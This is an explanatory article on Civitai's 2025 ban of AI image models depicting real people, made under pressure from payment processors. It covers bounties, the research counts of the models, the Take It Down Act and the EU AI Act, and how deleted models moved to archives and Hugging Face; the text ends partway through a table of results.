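# Civitai's 2025 removal of AI models of real people under payment-processor pressure

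## What Civitai hosted before the ban

On 22 May 2025 Civitai, a US website where users share image-generation models and the pictures they make with them, announced it was removing every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), the company called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The independent technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai also cited new rules in the United States and Europe.

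Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai in late 2022, two and a half years before the ban. He built it for hobbyists working with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and run at home. A year later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million funding round, which Civitai confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024.

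### LoRAs, Buzz and the path of a card payment

Most uploads to Civitai were add-ons to existing models. The best-known kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adds a new subject, such as one person's face, to an image model. An image model consists of very large tables of numbers, called weights, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computing power. A LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table W with d rows and k columns, training produces only a correction, the product of two thin tables B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the adapted model uses W + BA. If r is 8 and W measures 1,000 by 1,000, the add-on holds 16,000 numbers, while full retraining would adjust a million. A LoRA therefore takes little computing power to train, and the file is easy to share. It works only when attached to a base model, but one base model can take several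 add-ons.

A real-person likeness model, or likeness model for short, is a model, usually a LoRA, made to produce images of one identifiable person. Its output is a deepfake, meaning a synthetic image or video of an identifiable real person, sexual or not. Sexual deepfakes made or shared without the subject's consent are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which also includes real photographs.

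Users bought Buzz, the site's virtual currency, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar and spent it on generating images with the site's own tool, tipping model makers and funding bounties. A bounty is a public request with a reward in Buzz. The person posting it writes a title and description and can attach example pictures. Other users compete to fulfil the request, and one or more winners take the reward. Ghosh and colleagues found that 84% of the bounties they collected had ended in an award. About three in five asked for a LoRA, a tool that people could keep using long after the bounty ended.

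When a user bought Buzz with a card, Civitai sent the card details to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for websites. The processor passed the request to Civitai's bank, which sent it over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank approved the payment, the money came back along the same route, minus fees. The card networks set rules for the banks and processors that use them. A processor can stop serving a site that breaks those rules or the processor's own, and the site then loses its card income.

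Civitai took payments through Stripe in September 2023, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Stripe's standard charge was 2.9% plus 30 cents, or about 45 cents on Civitai's $5 monthly membership. Stripe's published terms prohibited all pornography, including consensual pornography. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that people looking for remedies should ask why Visa, Mastercard and PayPal supported such services.

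### The gap in the old policy

Civitai began with almost no rules. Staff copied its early terms of service from a standard hosting template and told users that "none of us are lawyers" (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*). In mid-2023, after complaints from users and perhaps with investors in mind, the company published a fuller policy. It prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and held pictures of them to a "conservative high school dress code". Software screened every uploaded image for mature content, and the company promised that a human moderator would review new images from any model marked as representing a real person. In November 2023 the company extended its content rules to images that users generated on the site.

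Gorwa and Veale point out that the manual check seemed to apply only if the uploader chose to tag the model as depicting a real person. Uploaders with bad intentions had good reason not to do so.

A larger gap, which better tagging would not have closed, was that the policy covered the images on display but not the models themselves. A likeness model of an actress complied as long as its sample images showed her clothed, and a model for depicting a sex act complied as long as the people in its samples were invented. Civitai hosted both kinds, and users could download them and combine them elsewhere, where the company could not see the results. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this a loophole. Civitai's policy said it believed that everyone "has the right to their own likeness", yet the company did not expressly prohibit models of people who had not consented.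 Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, did prohibit them on paper.

Users understood early on that Civitai could not take back a model they had already downloaded. When the site tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour saving every celebrity model on their list of favourites in case the site removed them. In April 2024 Civitai launched Vault, a private storage feature that let users keep access to a model after it was deleted from the site.

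### Two years of reporting, and Maier's answer

In August 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described nonconsensual sexual images that users had made by combining models. Users had posted them on Civitai itself, despite its rule about displayed images, and on its Discord chat server and elsewhere. The investigation also found that makers had trained some of the popular pornographic models on pictures from Reddit forums without asking the people in them. Farid told 404 Media that the threat had spread from people with a large digital footprint to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint".

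That autumn, Civitai introduced bounties, which rewarded users for making requested models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, published in November 2023, reported that many of the first requests were for celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. One Instagram influencer, told of a bounty for a model of her, said "I don't know what measures I could take". At least one request sought a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. One case cannot show how common such requests were, but it is the most troubling item in the early reporting, because the usual excuse for celebrity models, that they are fan art, does not apply to someone the public has never heard of. Gorwa and Veale described the same danger when they wrote that the site put the necessary tools within reach of an ex-partner or a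 stalker.

In response to pressure, Civitai introduced two measures in December 2023, the month it lost its cloud provider OctoML. One was a filter that blocked prompts pairing certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and the other was an automatic measure meant to keep children out of sexual images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* includes a test of the celebrity filter, which blocked some famous names but not others. Both measures applied only to the site's own image generator, not to the models that people downloaded.

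Maier gave his side that month in an interview with Sharon Goldman, who recounted it in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. He said most users were hobbyists making fan fiction, anime characters, photorealistic scenes and fashion images, and that a small portion of "bad actors" made the site an easy target. The company said that less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above. It objected that a 60% figure in 404 Media's coverage came from a sample of 50,000 images dating from June 2023, before the generator's public launch. Asked why he did not forbid sexual content and deepfakes, Maier, who grew up Mormon and said he was no great fan of pornography, cited the biblical parable of the weeds, in which servants who pull up the weeds too early would uproot the wheat too. He also argued that people building explicit models had advanced the rendering of human bodies in general, and that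 a model with gaps in its anatomy would draw other things, such as fingers, badly.

The technical argument has some merit as a defence of pornographic models, but it does little to justify likeness models, because a file that reproduces one actress's face does not help anyone draw better hands.

Maier's 20% figure is harder to accept. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites an earlier count in which 56% of images on the site were "not safe for work" in October 2023, two months before the interview, and 73% in April 2024. The paper's own data show the share rising from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024. Different definitions would not explain the discrepancy, because "PG-13 or above" is about as broad a category as the site's ratings allow, and a stricter definition would widen the gap. Perhaps the company was counting something other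 than images.

### Counting models and requests

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 87,000 models and 2 million images and found that people who made abusive content often gained prominence on the site. Most early research covered only one site or one kind of content. *Monet* (2026) surveyed harmful models across several hosting sites to address this limit.

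Hawkins and colleagues provide the fullest count of the likeness models. They used Civitai's public data interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and four in five were LoRAs. A smaller number on Hugging Face brings the study's total to almost 35,000. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television performers made up the largest group, followed by musicians, with noticeably fewer adult performers and internet personalities. Uploaders used the "Celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

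Sexual intent is harder to establish from such data, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide it. Only 46 of the celebrity models were tagged "nsfw" and 77 "nude", but 4,998 were tagged "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so their evidence consists of tags, names and descriptions. Some descriptions were frank about sexual content, including one that said a model of an adult performer tended to produce explicit images because of its training images.

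Fairly few people supplied the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one, about half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Money paid through the site does not seem to have been the main motive, since all the likeness models together had earned roughly $1,500 in Buzz tips. Status may have mattered more, as Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

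Wagner and Cetinic started with everything on the site. Their dataset covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, as of 19 January 2025. Among 221,304 add-ons, 33,804 (15.3%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks a model of a real individual. The researchers extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an entry only when at least two of the three gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 distinct individuals, most often actors; among women, adult performers came second. The method can only recognize people with a public record, so the count excludes private individuals, who have the fewest means of defending themselves.

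The two counts are within 2% of each other even though they rely on different labels, which is reassuring. Both are probably too low, since neither could detect unlabeled likeness models. The total was also still growing, with almost 2,400 new celebrity models in December 2024 alone, and Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media later reported that the site had hosted more than 50,000. The download figures are harder to interpret. They don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made, because one user may collect hundreds of models and never open them, and another may make thousands of images with one.

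In the same 2025 study, Wagner and Cetinic found that one of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on the whole site had a title referring to "nudifying" and about 363,000 downloads. This bears on the gap in the policy because the add-on depicted nobody in particular but was available on the same site as the 33,804 likeness models.

Bounties indicate what users wanted. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of them, posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025 (they describe this as 14 months, though the dates span more than 15). A language model sorted the requests by theme, and a person checked each one it had labelled a deepfake. This identified 323 requests for deepfakes, 6.7% of the total. Women were the targets in 290 of them (about 90%), and actors and actresses were again the largest professional group. Three posters claimed to be the person depicted, and a fourth, after other users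 questioned his request, said the pictures showed his wife, but nobody on the site could verify these claims.

| Deepfake bounties | Not explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 299 | 24 |
| Targeting women | 267 | 23 |
| Targeting men | 31 | 1 |
| Targeting a non-binary person | 1 | 0 |
| Showing Civitai's notice about real people | 85.6% | 58.3% |

The notice in the last row told users that only work-safe, non-commercial images of the person were allowed and offered that person a way to request removal. It was missing most often on explicit requests, where it mattered most. This pattern may have been less systematic than the percentages suggest, since 41.7% of 24 is only ten bounties. The count of 24 may also be too low. The language model refused to process very explicit pictures, so for bounties with adult-rated images the researchers relied on titles and descriptions and would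 have missed any request that identified its target only by photograph. The other 299 requests were not necessarily harmless either, because a poster who obtained a likeness LoRA through an innocuous bounty could use it privately for any purpose.

Deepfake requests were moderately concentrated among the most active users. The most active fifth of posters accounted for about 56% of deepfake bounties, compared with 53% of all non-explicit bounties and 49% of explicit ones. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone posts equally to 1 when one person posts everything, was 0.45 for deepfake bounties, 0.41 for non-explicit bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones. Banning the heaviest users would therefore have removed only part of the demand.

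Ghosh and colleagues published the bounty figures in January 2026, eight months after the ban, so the figures cannot have influenced Civitai's decision. The other two studies came out in May 2025, the month of the ban. Wagner and Cetinic posted theirs on 7 May, 15 days before Civitai's announcement. By then journalists had been describing the likeness models for almost two years, and the models had stayed up. When the site was a year old, Gorwa and Veale had suggested that people who wanted to rein in the worst model-sharing sites might also put pressure on them by making it difficult for them to receive payments.

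## How the ban came about, April to May 2025

The payment pressure that Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2023 reached Civitai in the spring of 2025, at first over pornography. On 23 April Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. The company's notice cited growing scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the bans to payment processors. Civitai later confirmed this in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a review of its moderation work that year, which said it had added content categories in April to meet payment processors' needs. New classification software let the company enforce them within hours.

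Civitai kept likeness models on the site for the moment, but removed them from its feeds and stopped their makers from collecting tips, advertising the models or selling early access, where users pay for a new model before its free release. Losing tips cannot have hurt the makers much, because likeness models had earned so little from them. Removal from the feeds probably mattered more to people who uploaded for status.

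### The week of 19 May

Four weeks later the company lost its card processor anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday, after which nobody could buy Buzz or start or renew a membership by card. Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships or bulk packs of Buzz before the deadline. It promised cryptocurrency payments that week, direct bank transfers for US users the week after, and cards again in June. The company said it had "months of runway" and that the site would continue unchanged. On 22 May it added that the processor had left a day early, without warning.

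Civitai's announcement of the likeness ban carries the same date. The *Policy Update* banned all depictions of real people, whether celebrities, influencers or private individuals, regardless of content rating. It also banned fan art of film characters if it showed the actor, and gave Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones as an example. Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short time. There was no exception for models of people who had consented, or for models users had made of themselves. Civitai said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow such models to return.

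Anyone who bought an annual membership on 20 May, on the assurance that nothing would change, saw a category of models disappear within days. 404 Media searched the site and reported on 27 May that models of real people were already gone. It also questioned how Civitai could enforce the rule for people who are not well known, since automated systems would not detect models of them. Private individuals had the most to gain from the ban but were therefore the hardest for the company to protect. Wagner and Cetinic's count of likeness models also misses models of people who are not well known.

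The sources differ by a day on both May announcements. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* says that Civitai posted the news about its processor on Monday (19 May), but the post is dated 20 May, and a later 404 Media article gives the same date as the post. For the likeness ban, 404 Media gives Friday, 23 May, and the post gives 22 May. Time zones could explain the first discrepancy, because a post written on Monday evening in Idaho would carry Tuesday's date on a server set to universal time, but they cannot explain the second, where the post has the earlier date. The dates on the posts seem more reliable, and the order of events is the same either way. 404 Media's article of 27 May also places the first rule changes "earlier this month", but Civitai's review puts them in April.

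### The alternatives

Alasdair Nicoll, Civitai's community manager, said the company's other options were to drop adult content, move it to a separate site that blocked visitors from certain countries, or accept only cryptocurrency.

Dropping adult content would have been the most direct way to satisfy a processor that disliked it, but it would have badly damaged the site, since most of its images were "not safe for work". A separate site would have meant running two services, but the idea was plausible, as Civitai regained card payments in October 2025 through a service called Civitai Green. Relying on cryptocurrency would have freed the company from card rules, but many hobbyists would probably not have bothered to acquire it for a $5 membership.

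Maier, Civitai's chief executive, told LA Weekly that the processor did not want to support platforms that allowed AI-generated explicit content. He said that "rather than remove that category" Civitai was signing up with a specialist high-risk processor, which takes on merchants that ordinary processors turn away.

Civitai called the likeness ban "a requirement". It may well have had no choice once it had decided to keep both pornography and card payments, but those decisions were its own, and it gave up the pictures of clothed film stars to keep the pornography.

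### Who asked for what

Civitai faced two demands from different companies, which accounts of the affair tend to conflate. The processor that left objected to explicit content, as Maier said. Civitai's notice of 20 May gave much the same reason, saying that some payment companies classed generative AI platforms as high risk, especially those that allowed users to post mature material. Neither explanation mentions likenesses. The demand to remove content depicting real people came from the prospective replacements, which the *Policy Update* called "specialist payment partners", and they wanted it done within the week.

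Firms prepared to handle pornography most likely objected to PG-rated pictures of real people, such as Harrison Ford, because of consent. A conventional pornography site can keep signed releases from its performers, but Civitai had none for the tens of thousands of likeness models it hosted. It already prohibited sexual images of real people, but only removing the models would close the gap in that policy. Civitai's mention of consent verification fits this explanation, although the company did not publish its partners' terms.

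Accounts of the April rules' purpose also differ somewhat. According to 404 Media, Civitai adopted them to comply with requests from the processor that then cut it off. When users asked why the company did not reverse them, Civitai replied that they had been "required just to initiate discussions with specialist payment processors". Both accounts could be true, since Civitai conceded in the same reply that the changes "didn't satisfy our former processor". By then, though, Civitai had a reason to present the unpopular rules as still useful.

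The only sources for this account are Civitai and its staff. Maier declined to name either the old processor or the new one, citing commercial negotiations. Stripe handled the site's payments in September 2023 but may not have been the processor in May 2025. Civitai also had a motive to blame someone else, because its customers were angry. Still, its claim that it acted under payment-processor pressure is credible. Civitai had defended likeness models through nearly two years of bad press, then removed them the same week its card income stopped, and that timing would be hard to explain without an outside demand.

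Nicoll also said that Visa and Mastercard had made demands, a claim that is harder to check. Civitai did not name a card network in either of its May notices. A website would normally hear of a network's objection from its processor, so Nicoll may have been passing on what a processor had told the company.

A site may be unable to tell which company is responsible for a payment restriction, as a dispute over adult games on the online store itch.io illustrates. According to Mashable, Stripe said it could not support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from its banking partners, although card networks generally did support it. Mastercard said in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. That denial does not cover Civitai, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Nicoll said, but Stripe's explanation suggests that such rules may also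 come from banks.

The ban also failed to bring card payments back in June, as Civitai had hoped it would. In November, Civitai wrote that the combination of AI content from users and open model sharing had "made even high-risk processors nervous". Removing real people addressed neither. The May notice had described the ban only as a condition for continuing talks.

### The Take It Down Act

Civitai's other stated reason was the law. In its notice, the company said it faced "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape" and cited two statutes, the newer of which was three days old.

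The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) passed the US Senate in February and the House of Representatives on 28 April, five days after Civitai's first restrictions. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* identifies two main changes to federal law: the act creates new crimes of publishing intimate images, and it requires platforms to remove such images when someone asks.

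The Act has one offence for authentic images and another for what it calls digital forgeries. A digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. Where the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery online and that:

- the person depicted had not consented to its publication;
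- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

For authentic images, the offence replaces the lack-of-consent condition with a requirement that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. That test would make little sense for a deepfake, which records no private moment. Both offences carry up to two years in prison. For images of minors, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire.

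Very little of what Civitai removed would meet this definition. A LoRA is a file of numbers, not an image, so uploading one does not publish a forgery, even if the file's only practical use is making forgeries. A picture of a clothed actress is not intimate, and anime-style drawings of real people would usually fall outside the definition too, because nobody would mistake them for photographs. The Act could apply to a user who made a realistic sexual image of a real person with a downloaded model and posted it, but Civitai's rules already prohibited such images on the site.

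The Act requires platforms to follow a removal procedure, which is a narrower duty than 404 Media suggested when it wrote that the Act "holds platforms liable" for nonconsensual AI-generated adult content. By 19 May 2026, a year after the signing, each covered platform had to give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image published without their consent. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

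Civitai fits the definition of a covered platform, which includes any public website that mainly provides a forum for material from its users. But the 48-hour deadline starts only when the platform receives a valid request about an intimate image. The section does not require platforms to search for such images beforehand, and it does not mention models. One clause protects platforms from liability for removing apparently unlawful material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. That might lead a cautious company to remove a doubtful sexual image, but it gives no reason to remove non-sexual depictions of characters such as Indiana Jones.

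### Enforcement since the ban

Prosecutors have used the Act mainly against people who published images. The first person convicted under it was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The Justice Department said he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he had used them to create over 700 images, and quoted experts who warned that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Strahler's case illustrates why critics worried about easy access to models, although he was convicted for how he used them.

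The Justice Department has also seized domains used to publish sexual deepfakes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry of prosecutions" and relayed another outlet's concerns about some of the cases.

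The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, Discord and X, shortly before the deadline, and began enforcement on 19 May 2026. The next day it warned a dozen companies that they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. These companies offered "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited complaints about sites that had missed the 48-hour limit.

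The FTC's letters to the nudify companies are the closest thing to a test of how the Act applies to tools. The FTC alleged that the companies violated the Act by giving victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. It did not claim that the Act prohibited the tools, although their sexual purpose is much more obvious than that of a typical celebrity LoRA. On that reading, Civitai could have kept its likeness models online and complied by answering removal requests about intimate images.

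### The EU AI Act

The other law Civitai cited, the European Union's AI Act, does cover non-sexual deepfakes. It defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Article 50 requires anyone who uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. It also requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, more than 14 months after Civitai's ban.

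A labelling rule only makes sense if the labelled picture may stay up. The duty to disclose also does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and according to Maier, most of Civitai's users fall into that group. The marking duty could apply to the image generator on Civitai's site, but the company could meet it without deleting any models of real people.

Neither law required Civitai to remove non-sexual models of real people, in May 2025 or later. The *Policy Update* made this unclear by following its summary of the legislation with "we have to comply". The laws may still have contributed indirectly by making payment companies more cautious. LA Weekly suggested that the old processor left to protect itself in case the Take It Down Act passed. The article offered no evidence from the processor, and it treated the law as a pending bill although Trump had signed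 it before the processor's last day. The Act does not require payment companies to remove anything, but a processor worried about its reputation, or about its bank's view of the risk, could have taken the new law as a reason to avoid a site known for deepfakes.

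## How creators reacted and where the models went

Civitai expected its likeness ban to upset people who had made nothing sexual. The *Policy Update* acknowledged that the ban would frustrate many users, and said the company had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content". Fan artists and satirists could comply with the old policy by keeping their sample images clean, but the ban removed their models regardless. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives the example of two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used to mock him, but the vast majority of the models in that investigation depicted female celebrities.

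Makers of adult content could stay, but some felt the site had become hostile to them. In *Beyond the Peak*, an article posted on Civitai in July 2025, one creator wrote that moderators were removing or hiding models without notice or explanation, and that stylised realism and "sensual" work were affected most. The creator also wrote that others were starting to host models elsewhere or treat Civitai as a portfolio. Many had moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, but it restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

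People who made nonconsensual intimate imagery also complained. In a Telegram channel devoted to such imagery, 404 Media saw users urge one another to save as many likeness models as they could, while others replied that the models were already gone. One prolific member wrote, "The removal of those models really affect me."

Some researchers who study this abuse welcomed the ban. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) cited it as proof that "effective action by hosting services is feasible", although their data suggest that some of the activity moved elsewhere.

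### Falling activity

Two articles by Civitai users give figures for the site's decline. One of them, *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*, tracks the use of its author's "sliders", add-ons that adjust one feature of an image, such as its lighting. Users generated a record 245,739 images with them on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first new rules. The daily total began a sustained fall on 8 May and settled at about 180,638 by early June.

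The author called this a 20% reduction, but the drop between the two totals is 26%. The 20% may refer to the intervening weeks, when use averaged about 45,000 images a day (18%) below the peak. Both comparisons start from the highest single day on record, which makes any later figure look worse.

This decline began two weeks before the likeness ban and affected models that did not depict anyone, so the ban cannot have started it. The author blamed the April rules, particularly new filters that seemed to hide permitted work too.

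*Beyond the Peak* reports that users published 6.15 million images across the whole site in March and 5.50 million in June, a fall of 11%. The daily average fell by about 8%, since March is a day longer. The number published in the first four days of July was 12% below the average for the same days in the previous four months, but those days included a US public holiday. The article identifies downturns in February, in April and from late June, but none in late May, when the ban took effect and card payments stopped. The count excludes private images, so it is a poor measure of nonconsensual ones, which people mostly made on their own computers or on other services.

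### How many models Civitai deleted

Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing at least 50,000 likeness models that had disappeared from Civitai. Before the ban, their own count and the one by Hawkins and colleagues were each only about 34,000.

Growth probably explains most of the difference. The earlier counts stopped in December 2024 and January 2025, when users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month. Four more months at that rate would bring the total to about 43,000. The earlier counts also missed unlabelled models, some of which Civitai may have found and removed. The larger number is therefore the better estimate of how many models the ban removed.

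### The archive and Hugging Face

Volunteers began organizing on Discord in early May, when Civitai indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. They sped up after the likeness ban. Their server had just over 100 members in late May and several hundred by mid-July. The volunteers were still finding deleted models then and uploading copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media had by that point found more than 5,000 of the models, about a tenth of those deleted.

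The copies had generic names and nothing on their pages showed whom they depicted, so neither a moderator nor a casual visitor would have recognized them. The volunteers kept an index elsewhere, and 404 Media identified the copies by checking the spreadsheet against it. More than 5,000 models must have survived, because that method could not detect copies missing from the index or files on people's own drives.

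Sources disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules allowed these models. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" but nothing that expressly prohibited likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues read the rules as prohibiting models of people who had not consented. *Monet* lists Hugging Face among seven hosting sites whose policies prohibit or restrict likenesses of real people. Under any of these readings, a model made to produce pornography of a named actress broke the rules.

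Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. About a week later, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reported that the models were still up. Transformer had also found one made to produce sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on the site for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban. A Hugging Face spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it. By 24 July the company had removed some, but not all, of the models on a list Transformer sent, and had not banned the few users responsible for most of the uploads.

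About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, along with some or all of the earlier uploaders' material, but most of those uploaders still had accounts. Another user was hosting more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. In July, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers had found most of the site's models would generate nonconsensual deepfakes. That presumably refers to the image models they examined, since Hugging Face hosts many other kinds.

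Hugging Face mostly removed files that someone had reported, which is slow when files are uploaded in bulk. *Monet* traced 3,820 archived files to 942 repositories (the site's project folders) and only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had a blank or missing description, and users will report few files that they can't identify. Closing the busiest accounts would probably have removed far more files than acting on journalists' lists did.

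### What remained on Civitai

Civitai's removal was incomplete. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review found that deepfake bounties from before the ban were still live on the site and that users could still buy many of the winning files. There were probably few of these files compared with the 50,000 deleted models, since Ghosh and colleagues had identified only 323 deepfake requests in more than 15 months of bounties. But they should have been among the easiest to find, because each appeared next to a public request naming the person it was meant to depict.

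### Did removed models stay within reach?

Four studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether banned material and activity moved to other sites, known as displacement, or declined overall. Two examined what happened to the files.

*Monet* covers 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes that at least one major hosting site prohibited or restricted. The researchers searched eight sites with 99 keywords, such as "nudify", and used a language model to sort the results. One of the eight is an archive that lists models from other sites and links to copies. The number of new harmful models peaked in April 2025, and nearly half of that month's total reached the archive from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the first rule changes and four weeks before the likeness ban.

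The researchers suggest that the rules influenced where developers put their models, but it seems more likely that a few archivists copied the models to the archive in bulk. Everything on the archive came from somewhere else, and thousands of developers are unlikely to have all moved on the same day. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

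The study's most quoted figure is that 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive. The share of banned models that survived is unknown, because the researchers did not know how many had disappeared altogether. The 997 models make up about 4% of all the harmful models in the study.

The figure is also weak evidence about the likeness ban, because the whole sample included only 935 likeness models. A search for words such as "nudify" would miss a file labelled only with an actress's name, and Civitai had deleted most of its likeness models before the researchers finished collecting data in May 2026.

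For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 80,366 posts from a board for sexual requests on the anonymous forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Users had shared working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, and 864 of these were LoRAs of a specific person. Nearly all the identifiable subjects were female celebrities. One archive supplied 98.7% of the sexual models, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original host at least once.

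This is better evidence than *Monet* offers that people still use deleted likeness models. But the researchers counted only links that still worked, so their data exclude models that had vanished completely, and 63% is not a survival rate. They also did not separate deletions by Civitai from those by Hugging Face, or say how many came after the 2025 ban. Some creators may have removed their own files.

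### Did the activity move?

The other two studies measured activity on forums. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board, along with 78,308 Reddit posts and comments, from 9 June to 21 November 2025. On 4chan, mentions of LoRAs, other models and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August, about two months after Civitai's ban, which the researchers described as "possible displacement". But their data began 18 days after the ban, so they could not compare the rise with activity before it. The delay also weakens their explanation, because users who had lost their main source of models would presumably have looked for another at once. Tensor.Art's restrictions in July fit the timing at least as well.

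*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the combined effect of the House vote on the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure of MrDeepfakes on 5 May, using data from before and after both events. It did not test the effect of Civitai's ban. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. When it closed, it announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed that the Act led the provider to leave.

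The researchers used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event. They took weekly posts in the deepfake section of a pornography forum and looked for a mixture of the forum's other sections that had followed the same path before the event. If y(t) is the number of deepfake posts in week t and x₁(t), x₂(t) and so on are the numbers in the other sections, the method chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and together equal to 1, so that

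w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

stays as close as possible to y(t) in the weeks before the event. The same mixture then serves as the forecast for the weeks afterwards, and the gap between y(t) and the forecast is the estimated effect.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected that section instead. They ranked the sections by how much the forecast for each one worsened after the event. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

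Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied 4chan's board for sexual requests and two sites they did not name, over 48 weeks from November 2024. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, sexual requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
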